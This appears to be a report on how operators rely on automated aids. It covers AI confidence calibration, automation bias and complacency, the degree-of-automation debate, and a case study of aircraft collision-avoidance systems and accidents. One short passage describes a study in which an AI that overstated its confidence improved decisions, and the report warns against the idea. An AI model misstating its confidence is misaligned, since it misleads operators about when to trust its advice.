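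Even a perfectly calibrated aid may not help the operator decide which advice to doubt. Suppose two aids are each right in 70 cases out of 100. The first states 70% confidence every time, so it is well calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The second states 90% confidence in 60 cases and is right in 54 of them, and states 40% in the other 40 and is right in 16. It is equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but its confidence shows the operator which cases to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity.

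Badly calibrated probabilities can lead an operator who follows the cost-loss rule to choose the more expensive option. Suppose an aid displays a 5% chance of overload in each of 100 cases, but overloads follow in 20. An operator with a 10% threshold takes no precautions, and the overloads cost 2,000. Taking precautions every time would have cost 1,000, so the operator loses twice as much despite applying the rule correctly. If the aid displayed 20% when the true chance was 5%, the operator would make the opposite mistake and spend 1,000 on precautions to avoid losses of 500.

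Operators may not notice when a system's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people had difficulty detecting this mismatch in an AI, and that its confidence figures led them to rely on it at the wrong times. A second experiment warned participants about the problem, for example by explaining that an AI might claim 70% confidence when it was right 90% of the time. The warnings helped participants recognise the mismatch, but participants then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve. It is better to correct the confidence figures before operators see them.

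*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This is probably because people often give too little weight to good advice, and the exaggerated confidence offsets this. Exaggerating confidence in a control room would be risky, because it would also make wrong advice more convincing, and operators who discovered the exaggeration might stop believing the display altogether.

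### Mixed results with AI confidence

Recent experiments have found different effects of an AI's stated confidence on people. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low confidence made users trust the AI less, agree with it less often and take longer to reach a diagnosis. High confidence raised trust slightly. These effects are roughly what a designer would want, provided the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

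Other studies found weaker effects. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with an AI's help, and the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

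What people already know about the AI may explain part of the disagreement. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports an experiment in which the confidence attached to each prediction had little effect on trust, while the AI's stated accuracy and observed record had a larger effect. A person who has watched an aid succeed 50 times has some reason to discount a low confidence figure on the next case. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots also had an overall accuracy figure, but the aid's performance varied during the flight and the consequences of a wrong response soon became obvious.

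People's confidence in their own judgment also affects how much advice they accept. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 experts received advice from an AI. When the advice came without explanations, those who were more confident in their decisions accepted less of it. Experts may have good reason to be reluctant, but people without expertise can be reluctant too. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) got 37% of answers right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's prediction. They would have done much better by always copying the AI, which they knew had historically been right about 76% of the time.

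The content of advice may also affect whether people accept it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected an AI's confident judgments when these accused someone. An operator might similarly resist a confident recommendation to shut down a plant, but this would need to be tested.

The format can even reverse the effect. Markus and colleagues had 104 people, about half of them students, choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies, and participants knew that its top-ranked reply was right 80% of the time. One group saw the AI's confidence as decimals, and the other saw it as traffic lights. For two of the ten emails, the top-ranked reply was wrong and the second was right.

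| | AI's first choice (wrong) | AI's second choice (right) | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One email | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 96% | 84% |
| Another email | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 66% | 88% |

In one email, the red light probably discouraged people from choosing the right answer. In the other, two answers had yellow lights, so the colours did not distinguish them, but the decimals still showed which had the higher confidence. Because there were only two such emails, their content could also explain the difference. The experiment had no group without confidence information, so it cannot show whether either format was better than giving none. It shows how a colour boundary can hide or exaggerate a small difference, as it can in a risk matrix.

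Studies also differ in what they measure. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations. In one that deliberately introduced errors, people's stated trust fell more than their reliance did. None of the six formally checked whether people's reliance matched the AI's performance. Researchers using only a questionnaire could therefore conclude that a confidence display had made operators more careful when they were still following the same bad advice.

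*Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes that a medical AI should give doctors a recommendation only when its confidence passes a threshold, which spares them from checking poor suggestions. The AI's confidence must still be well calibrated, since an overconfident AI's worst mistakes would pass the threshold. Doctors could also mistake the lack of a recommendation for an all-clear, as operators can when an alarm is silent, so the display should state that the AI has examined the case and has no recommendation.

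## Information, advice or automatic action

When a machine detects a problem, it can describe the problem on a status display, recommend a response on a command display, or carry out the response itself. If a vessel's outlet is restricted, for example, a status display might read "outlet restricted" and a command display "cut the feed", while an automatic trip would cut the feed without waiting for the operator. These three options correspond to the last three of the four stages described earlier.

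A command saves the operator from working out a response, which can take longer than an emergency allows. But an operator who works out the response may notice that the machine's diagnosis doesn't fit the situation. Whether a command is better than information alone depends mainly on how often the machine is wrong and how much time the operator has.

### Status and command displays in icing

In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published an experiment that compared the two kinds of display in simulated aircraft icing. Wing ice and tail ice call for nearly opposite recoveries from a stall. The pilot should lower the nose and add power in a wing stall, but pull back and raise the flaps in a tail stall, where the nose drops by itself.

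Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a motion simulator that reproduced the shaking ice causes. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tail in eight and nowhere in the other four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond. Each aid was right 70% of the time.

Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots with no aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did more harm with the command display than with the status display, and more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

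Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, gave some stall rates from the experiment, without separating the two displays. The rate was 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. For an aid that is right 70% of the time, the average would be

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

which is worse than having no aid. At these rates, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. This is a rough figure from one simulator, but it is well above the 70% that Wickens and Dixon estimated from other tasks.

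The command display may have done more harm because its advice was harder to check, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Tail ice tends to shake the controls, while wing ice tends to shake the whole airframe, so a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can check that diagnosis against the shaking. A pilot told to pull back must first work out which diagnosis the command implies.

Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The pilots also encountered ice on most approaches and received wrong information on almost a third of them, so they had good reason to be suspicious. An airline pilot whose aid had been right for years might follow its first wrong command even more readily.

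### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias means relying on a machine despite other available evidence that it is wrong. An operator may follow its bad advice, which is an error of commission, or miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, which is an error of omission.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999. Students performed a simulated flight task using gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that told them when to act. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% on the same events for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

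Professionals make these errors too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. In another study, radiologists misclassified mammograms when given wrong answers that they believed came from an AI program. Clinicians can still resist bad advice, as they did in most cases in the heart study.

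Complacency means failing to monitor a system adequately because it usually works. Slides published by NASA cite a 1985 China Airlines flight whose crew did not monitor engine thrust. One of the Boeing 747's four engines lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust while the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control.

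Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on complacency in 1993. Participants steered a target and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. They were supposed to catch any faults it missed. They caught 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, participants had only the engine gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the missed faults. Complacency therefore seems to depend on competing tasks as well as trust.

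An operator can sensibly check a reliable system less often. If a pump controller fails once in ten years, an operator who checks it every minute will neglect something more important. Researchers can call an operator complacent only if they know how often a well-informed operator would have checked. This standard partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism that complacency is a folk notion, because an experiment can measure checking and missed faults separately.

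### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

If people check a machine's work less as it does more, a higher degree of automation should improve routine work but make failures more damaging. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two co-authors tested it by combining the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

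The conditions within each experiment were ranked, with manual work lowest. One system ranked above another if it did more of the work at the same stage, if its help came at a later stage, or both. A system that chose an action therefore ranked above one that only analysed information. These rules could not rank more help at an early stage against less help at a later one, but no experiment in the set made that comparison.

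The team also ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Suppose people in an experiment with three aids do significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two. The automation ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and the performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, where 3 is best. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is 0.82. It would be 1 if the two rankings agreed completely and −1 if one reversed the other.

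The team then averaged these correlations across experiments.

| Effect of more automation on | Experiments | Average rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

With more automation, people did better in routine work and reported a somewhat lower workload. They also tended to have lower situation awareness and to do worse when the automation failed. These are correlations between rankings, so they do not show how large the changes were. An aid that cut errors by 2% would have the same rank as one that cut them by half if both differences were statistically significant.

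Each p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong, in the predicted direction, if automation had no effect. Two-tailed tests, which count correlations in either direction, would roughly double these one-tailed values, and only the benefit to routine performance would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that automation helps when it works is therefore much stronger than the evidence that more automation makes its failures worse.

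In the six experiments that compared support for analysing information with support for choosing actions, the correlation for routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation for performance after a failure fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that harm is most likely to begin when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. They reasoned that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation.

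The −0.90 correlation is less reliable than it looks. According to the meta-analysis's table, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Two of the meta-analysis's authors helped run both of those experiments.

The icing experiment was one of the six, but it counted only towards the benefit in routine work. Onnasch and colleagues limited the failure measure to complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. The icing aid kept working but gave wrong information, which tests whether operators notice a mistake rather than whether they can still do the job themselves. The experiment supports the same boundary between analysis and action, but it is a different kind of evidence from the −0.90.

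### Licensed nuclear crews

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed nuclear crews on a full-scope simulator. Eight crews worked with computerised procedures at four degrees of automation, starting with a manual version.

Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the reactor's pressure-relief valves. One valve stuck open. The crew could stop the loss of coolant by closing a second valve, as the operators at Three Mile Island could have done. The faulty relief valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown.

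Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction that it would fall. They did not find the predicted effects on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued, giving five reasons, that the experiment had not tested the effect properly.

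Their first objection was that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. When equipment breaks, more help from a correctly working fault-management aid may well be useful. The stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure from moving to its next step, and the crew had to deal with that, so the valve failure was not entirely separate from the procedure system. But the system never gave the crew a wrong instruction, so the experiment does not show whether crews would have caught one.

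The second objection concerned the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This is the most serious objection, because the rise in awareness was the main result that contradicted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning countered that the meta-analysis also used indirect signs of awareness, such as whether people followed bad advice. Their reply weakens the meta-analysis's figure for awareness but doesn't strengthen their own.

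Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), adding data from two more scenarios. They calculated that the analysis then had a statistical power of 94%, but they still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. Power depends on the size of the effect researchers are looking for, so this result makes a large penalty unlikely but cannot exclude a small one.

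The other two objections were that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, and that the paper gave too little weight to the crews' own reports. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning show that crews reported poorer cooperation with the automation and more difficulty staying in the loop as the degree of automation rose, although their measured performance did not get worse. The reports may reflect unfamiliar software, but they could also be an early sign of trouble that an experiment with eight crews and one kind of fault did not expose.

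The nuclear results are decent evidence that automating a procedure does not necessarily make a crew worse at handling broken equipment. An earlier experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning describe supports the same conclusion, as automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most of the participants were engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

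Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson (2015) compared three levels of automation with professional rail signallers. At the lowest level, the signaller was responsible for every train movement. At the middle level, trains followed predefined paths, and at the highest, a computer set routes using the timetable. Signallers reported less workload as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running, and their performance varied least at the highest level. The middle level gave much of the benefit, potentially at lower cost. These results favour automation, but they may not apply when the computer sets the wrong route, which is a different problem from a disrupted timetable.

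### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve led to a wider one in 2024, when a journal published Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* with 15 commentaries. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Laboratory studies often use a sudden, unexplained loss of function, while in real accidents the automation may do exactly what its designers intended.

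In the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam, a faulty altimeter falsely indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle reduced engine power as it would for a landing. Nothing was wrong with the throttle system itself, but it was slowing the aircraft dangerously. For the crew, this was an automation failure, even if an engineer might not call it one.

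Skraaning and Jamieson distinguished faults in the automation itself from failures arising through its connections to other equipment, and from breakdowns in how people and automation work together. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether or not the automation has failed. This advice is useful to designers, but experimenters still have to decide which failure to simulate.

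Critics also objected that every scenario in the nuclear experiment involved a stuck valve, so the crews probably expected one after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the solution. One of the critics did accept that a fault in the underlying equipment was a realistic test of automation.

Critics also cited accidents. Of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Valerie Gawron documented in 2019, about 58% involved crews who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. The problem therefore also occurs outside laboratories, but the list cannot show whether accidents become more likely as automation increases, because it leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident.

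The contributors agreed more about the need for better experiments. Most studies present several failures in one session, although people often miss the first and get better at catching later ones. For the exchange, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that tested failures arising through connections between systems.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* lists four influences on how much people depend on an aid's advice: the aid's reliability, the difficulty of the problem, how understandable the aid is, and whether it recommends an action or only diagnoses. It notes that most earlier research on the first three used aids that only diagnosed. Those findings may not apply to command displays. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) raises the question of whether the lumberjack effect holds for generative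 AI, since the classic studies used trained operators in limited domains.

Designers have more reason to be wary of commands that may be wrong, particularly when the operator has little else to check them against, than of automation in general. The evidence does not support a general rule that every increase in automation makes failures worse.

### The break-even point

A designer can compare command and status displays by measuring operators' error rates with each in a simulator. Suppose that when the aid is right, operators respond wrongly in 1% of cases with the command display and 4% with the status display. When the aid is wrong, the error rates are 60% with the command display and 30% with the status display. These figures are invented but follow the pattern of the icing experiment.

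If the aid is wrong in a share *w* of cases, the error rates are

commands: 1% × (1 − *w*) + 60% × *w*

status: 4% × (1 − *w*) + 30% × *w*

The two are equal when *w* is 1/11, or about 9%. Commands are better only if the aid is wrong less often than that.

| Share of cases in which the aid is wrong | Errors with commands | Errors with status |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
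| 9.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 18.7% | 11.8% |

Commands improve performance by 3 percentage points when the aid is right and worsen it by 30 when the aid is wrong, so they break even when the aid is wrong in 3 ÷ (3 + 30), or about 9%, of cases.

The designer should also consider having no aid. If unaided operators make errors in 10% of cases, commands are the best choice when the aid is wrong up to 9% of the time, status information from 9% to about 23%, and no aid beyond that. Commands become worse than no aid when the aid is wrong about 15% of the time. A status display is safer when the aid's exact reliability is unknown.

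A plant would need to see the aid get about 32 independent cases in a row right to be reasonably confident that it was on the right side of the break-even point, because an aid that was wrong 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. Serious faults are rare, so most of these cases would have to come from a simulator, which may not include the conditions that cause the aid to fail.

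The calculation also assumes that operators behave the same way however reliable the aid is, which complacency makes doubtful. If an aid is almost always right, operators may stop checking its commands and follow 90% of the wrong ones instead of 60%. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even point falls to about 5%. Improving an aid can therefore make commands more attractive while making each remaining mistake more dangerous.

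Some errors also do more harm than others. If a wrong response caused by bad advice does three times as much harm as other wrong responses, perhaps because the operator persists with it for longer, the designer should count the 30-point penalty as 90. The break-even point then falls from 9% to about 3%.

Operators can also reject correct advice. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* calls this "disuse" and uses "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice. Disuse raises the error rate when the aid is right, and a command display loses some of its advantage if operators distrust it. Showing the aid's current confidence, as described in the previous section, could help with both misuse and disuse if the confidence is well calibrated.

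### When there is little time

A status display helps only if the operator has time to turn a diagnosis into a response. Suppose that in a fast emergency, operators' error rate with status information rises to 15% when the aid is right and 50% when it is wrong, while their error rate with commands stays at 1% and 60%. Commands then lower the error rate by 14 points when the aid is right and raise it by 10 when it is wrong. The two formats now produce equal error rates when the aid is wrong 58% of the time, up from 9%.

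Bragg and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the icing results. They suggested that a command display may be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. A status display may be better if a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time. These criteria conflict when a problem is urgent and a wrong action would also have severe consequences.

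The time available can determine whether to use information, advice or automatic action. In the vessel example from the discussion of alarms, the operator has four minutes before the trip and needs three to cut the feed, which leaves one minute to decide. If choosing a response takes 90 seconds with a status display and 20 seconds with a command display, only the command display is fast enough. If the vessel would reach the trip level in less than three minutes, neither display can help, and the plant has to depend on automatic action.

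The same reasoning supports the expert panel's recommendation, after the Iberian blackout, to switch shunt reactors automatically. Letting an operator veto an automatic action adds little protection when a grid collapses so quickly, because deciding whether to veto the action takes about as long as choosing it.

Automatic action is easiest to justify when a mistaken action does little harm. The plant can accept many false trips of the vessel's feed to avoid one spill, although shutting down and restarting a unit also carry risks. Aircraft icing has no similarly low-risk automatic response, because the recovery for one kind of stall makes the other worse.

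## Collision warnings in aircraft: a worked case

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) uses every form of support discussed so far. It displays nearby aircraft, warns pilots about one that may come too close, and commands a climb or descent if the danger grows. On some aircraft, the autopilot carries out the command. Large airliners must carry TCAS in case controllers and pilots fail to keep aircraft apart.

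### From traffic display to command

TCAS sends radio queries to other aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically, usually with their altitude. It works out the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes. The traffic display shows where each aircraft is and how far above or below the pilot's own. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), TCAS measures the direction to another aircraft too crudely to show which way that aircraft is heading, so pilots have to watch its symbol move to find out.

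TCAS issues a traffic advisory when another aircraft may come too close. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow. The pilots should look for it and prepare to respond, but they must not manoeuvre on this warning alone.

If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "Climb, climb". These commands are only vertical. The vertical speed scale shows a red range to leave and a green range to enter. When both aircraft have working systems, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Crews should respond within five seconds, or within two and a half if the command strengthens or reverses.

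### Time to collision

TCAS times its alerts mainly by how long the aircraft have left:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots would meet in 4 ÷ 480 hours, or 30 seconds. At 120 knots, they would meet in two minutes. An alert based on distance alone would therefore come too late for fast encounters or too early for slow ones.

The FAA gives thresholds of 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach for traffic advisories and 15 to 35 seconds for resolution advisories, with the longer times at higher altitudes. Two aircraft 30 seconds from closest approach would already have a resolution advisory at cruising altitude, but not even a traffic advisory near the ground. The aircraft must also be close in altitude, or about to be.

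The time rule fails when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 10 knots have three minutes left, so the rule produces no alert. But if one turns towards the other and the closing speed jumps to 200 knots, they have nine seconds. TCAS therefore also has a minimum distance, below which it treats the aircraft as too close whatever their closing speed. For resolution advisories, this distance ranges from 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles.

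### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had begun to descend, and the controller, who could not see the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

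Maneuvering against a coordinated command can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same altitude, one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, and each aircraft can move 500 feet vertically before they meet. If both crews comply, the aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart. If one complies and the other stays level, they pass 500 feet apart. If one complies and the other moves the wrong way, they are still at the same altitude when they meet.

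The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, afterwards made clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, notes an exception for greater dangers, such as terrain or a stall. The rule leaves pilots little to decide, but they have only seconds to act, and a controller who cannot see the advisory may contradict it.

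Engineers also changed the software. According to the FAA, version 7.1 is better at reversing commands when two aircraft chase each other vertically, as they did over Überlingen.

### How often pilots comply

*TCAS RA not followed* (Blajev and Drozdowski) gives an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more when pilots comply better. Many pilots don't comply fully. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 resolution advisories from a year of radar data over central and western Europe. Both work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across the continent.

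The researchers scored each pilot's response in two ways. The first method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with fixed limits, and counted 38% of responses as correct. The second allowed for a five-second reaction and a normal rate of acceleration, and counted 55% as correct. A further 31% were in the right direction but too weak. Responses to commands to climb or descend were the worst, with no more than 33% correct by either method.

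The first method also produced a figure of 34% for aircraft that manoeuvred in the wrong direction, which OPSGROUP repeated. The second method produced a figure of about 1%. Michalski and Drozdowski suspected that the first method overcounted. An aircraft told to level off is still descending while it reduces its descent rate, which probably explains much of the difference.

Other studies report different rates. Fortune (2015) cited an earlier EUROCONTROL finding that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. In the experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. A pilot who starts two seconds late, for example, has not complied fully but may still comply for most of the advisory. The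 radar study also did not examine why pilots failed to comply. Some may have had the other aircraft in sight and considered the command unnecessary.

The wording of a command can cause errors too. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 whose crew received the advisory "adjust vertical speed" while climbing. The pilot sharply increased the rate of climb, and the aircraft nearly hit another. This advisory always called for a lower rate, but its wording left that out. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off".

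Airbus had the autopilot fly the advisories on its A380 and A350, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50SkyShades. The function also guides crews who are flying by hand. The case for automating the response is strong because the command is simple and delay is dangerous. However, Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance for commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

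Whatever its form, an advisory cannot help if TCAS is in a mode that does not issue it. Michalski and Drozdowski examined about 122,000 airline flights over 14 days and found 696 on which TCAS was set to give traffic advisories only. They believed that crews had selected the wrong mode on most of these flights. Another 1,715 flights had no working TCAS.

### Advice from a probabilistic model

TCAS projects the aircraft's present motion forward and applies fixed rules to the result. This causes unnecessary alerts when an aircraft climbs quickly towards another but is about to level off 1,000 feet below it. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, uses a model of the ways the aircraft might move and how likely each is.

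Engineers assign a very large penalty to a near-collision, a small one to an alert, and further penalties to disruptive changes such as reversing a command. A computer works out in advance which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each of a very large number of situations, and stores the results in tables. The calculation also treats pilots' response times as uncertain. In flight, the system estimates the current situation from its sensors and looks up the penalties about once a second.

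Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. The risks below are invented, and the risk of waiting already takes into account that an alert can still be given later.

| Situation | Collision risk if it waits | Expected cost | Collision risk if it alerts now | Expected cost, with the alert | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft still far apart | 0.05% | 5 | 0.01% | 11 | Wait |
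| A few seconds later | 0.5% | 50 | 0.05% | 15 | Alert |

This approach extends the cost-loss rule from the discussion of uncertainty to a decision the system can postpone. Engineers can adjust the balance between safety and unnecessary alerts by changing the costs, without rewriting a long list of rules. But a table of costs is harder to explain to a pilot than "30 seconds left".

FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65% in simulations of real encounters. The standard for ACAS Xa was ready in 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and no airliner was using the system when the NTSB reported in January 2026.

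### Waiting until the last moment

The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter in 2014. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled its nose up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control only when the path is about to touch a safety margin above the terrain. It then flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

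A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second loses 100 metres of height each second. A pull-up at 5 g needs about 140 metres of height, and taking a second to roll level uses another 100. Automatic recovery can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 240 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to react would have to come at about 740 metres, and would go off repeatedly during ordinary low flying. Automatic recovery can cause fewer nuisance alerts than a warning because it doesn't have to allow time for the pilot to react.

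By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving seven F-16s and eight pilots, and the count has risen since. In one case a student lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. Saves like this are convincing evidence that the system prevented a crash, since an unconscious pilot could not have responded to a warning. Cases with a conscious pilot are less certain, because the pilot might have recovered without the system.

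This approach won't work unchanged in airliners. Terrain stays where it is, but another aircraft may turn, climb or respond to its own advisory, so a last-moment manoeuvre could fail. Airliners and their passengers also can't withstand the manoeuvre a fighter uses to recover.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet was circling to land at night, and the helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River. The controller had approved the helicopter crew's request to keep clear of the jet by sight.

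The NTSB established which alerts people received and simulated others that better equipment could have given.

| Seconds before the collision | Alert | Received? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Jet crew: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" | No, simulated |
| 48 | Helicopter crew: traffic alert from a tablet | No, simulated |
| 28 | Jet crew: traffic advisory from ACAS Xa | No, simulated |
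| 26 | Controller: conflict alert | Yes |
| 20 | Jet crew: "Traffic, traffic" | Yes |

The controller was talking to another helicopter when the conflict alert began. About six seconds later he asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. One of the Army pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during this instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind". The controller never warned the jet's crew.

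Conflict alerts were common at the tower, as they are elsewhere, and many needed no action. This one looked and sounded the same as the rest, so the controller had to judge its severity himself. Tones from conflict alerts are audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the preceding half hour.

The jet's crew got a traffic advisory at a height of 448 feet, while turning onto their final approach, one of the busiest moments of the flight. Their training barred them from manoeuvring in response to it. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact. The helicopter had no built-in traffic alerts, and its crew's helmets could not receive sound from their tablets.

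TCAS issued no resolution advisory because it blocks them below 900 feet during descent. Its designers set this limit so that aircraft waiting on the ground would not trigger nuisance commands in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the limit. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots what the limit was, and only one knew. A pilot who doesn't know the limit could take the absence of a command to mean that the conflict is not serious.

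Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not have been enough, because ACAS Xa withholds advisories below the same altitude. When the NTSB simulated ACAS Xa with advisories allowed down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. That result applies to only one encounter and assumes the crew would have followed the advisories, which the NTSB thought was probable. A lower limit could also bring back unnecessary advisories close to the ground, so the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate the change before requiring it.

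The NTSB also recommended ACAS X on new and existing airliners, conflict alerts that show controllers how serious a conflict is, and traffic advisories that state where to look. It wanted all aircraft in busy airspace to receive position broadcasts from other aircraft, with alerts that pilots can hear. But it listed the limits of the alerting systems only as a contributing factor. The main causes it identified included a helicopter route placed close to a landing path and the reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

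The FAA removed that section of the route in March 2025 and restricted the use of two runways during certain helicopter operations. Changes to the alerts have been slower. An FAA official said at the NTSB's hearing that the agency supported requiring aircraft to receive position broadcasts, but the FAA still had no such rule ten months after the route closed, when the NTSB published its report.

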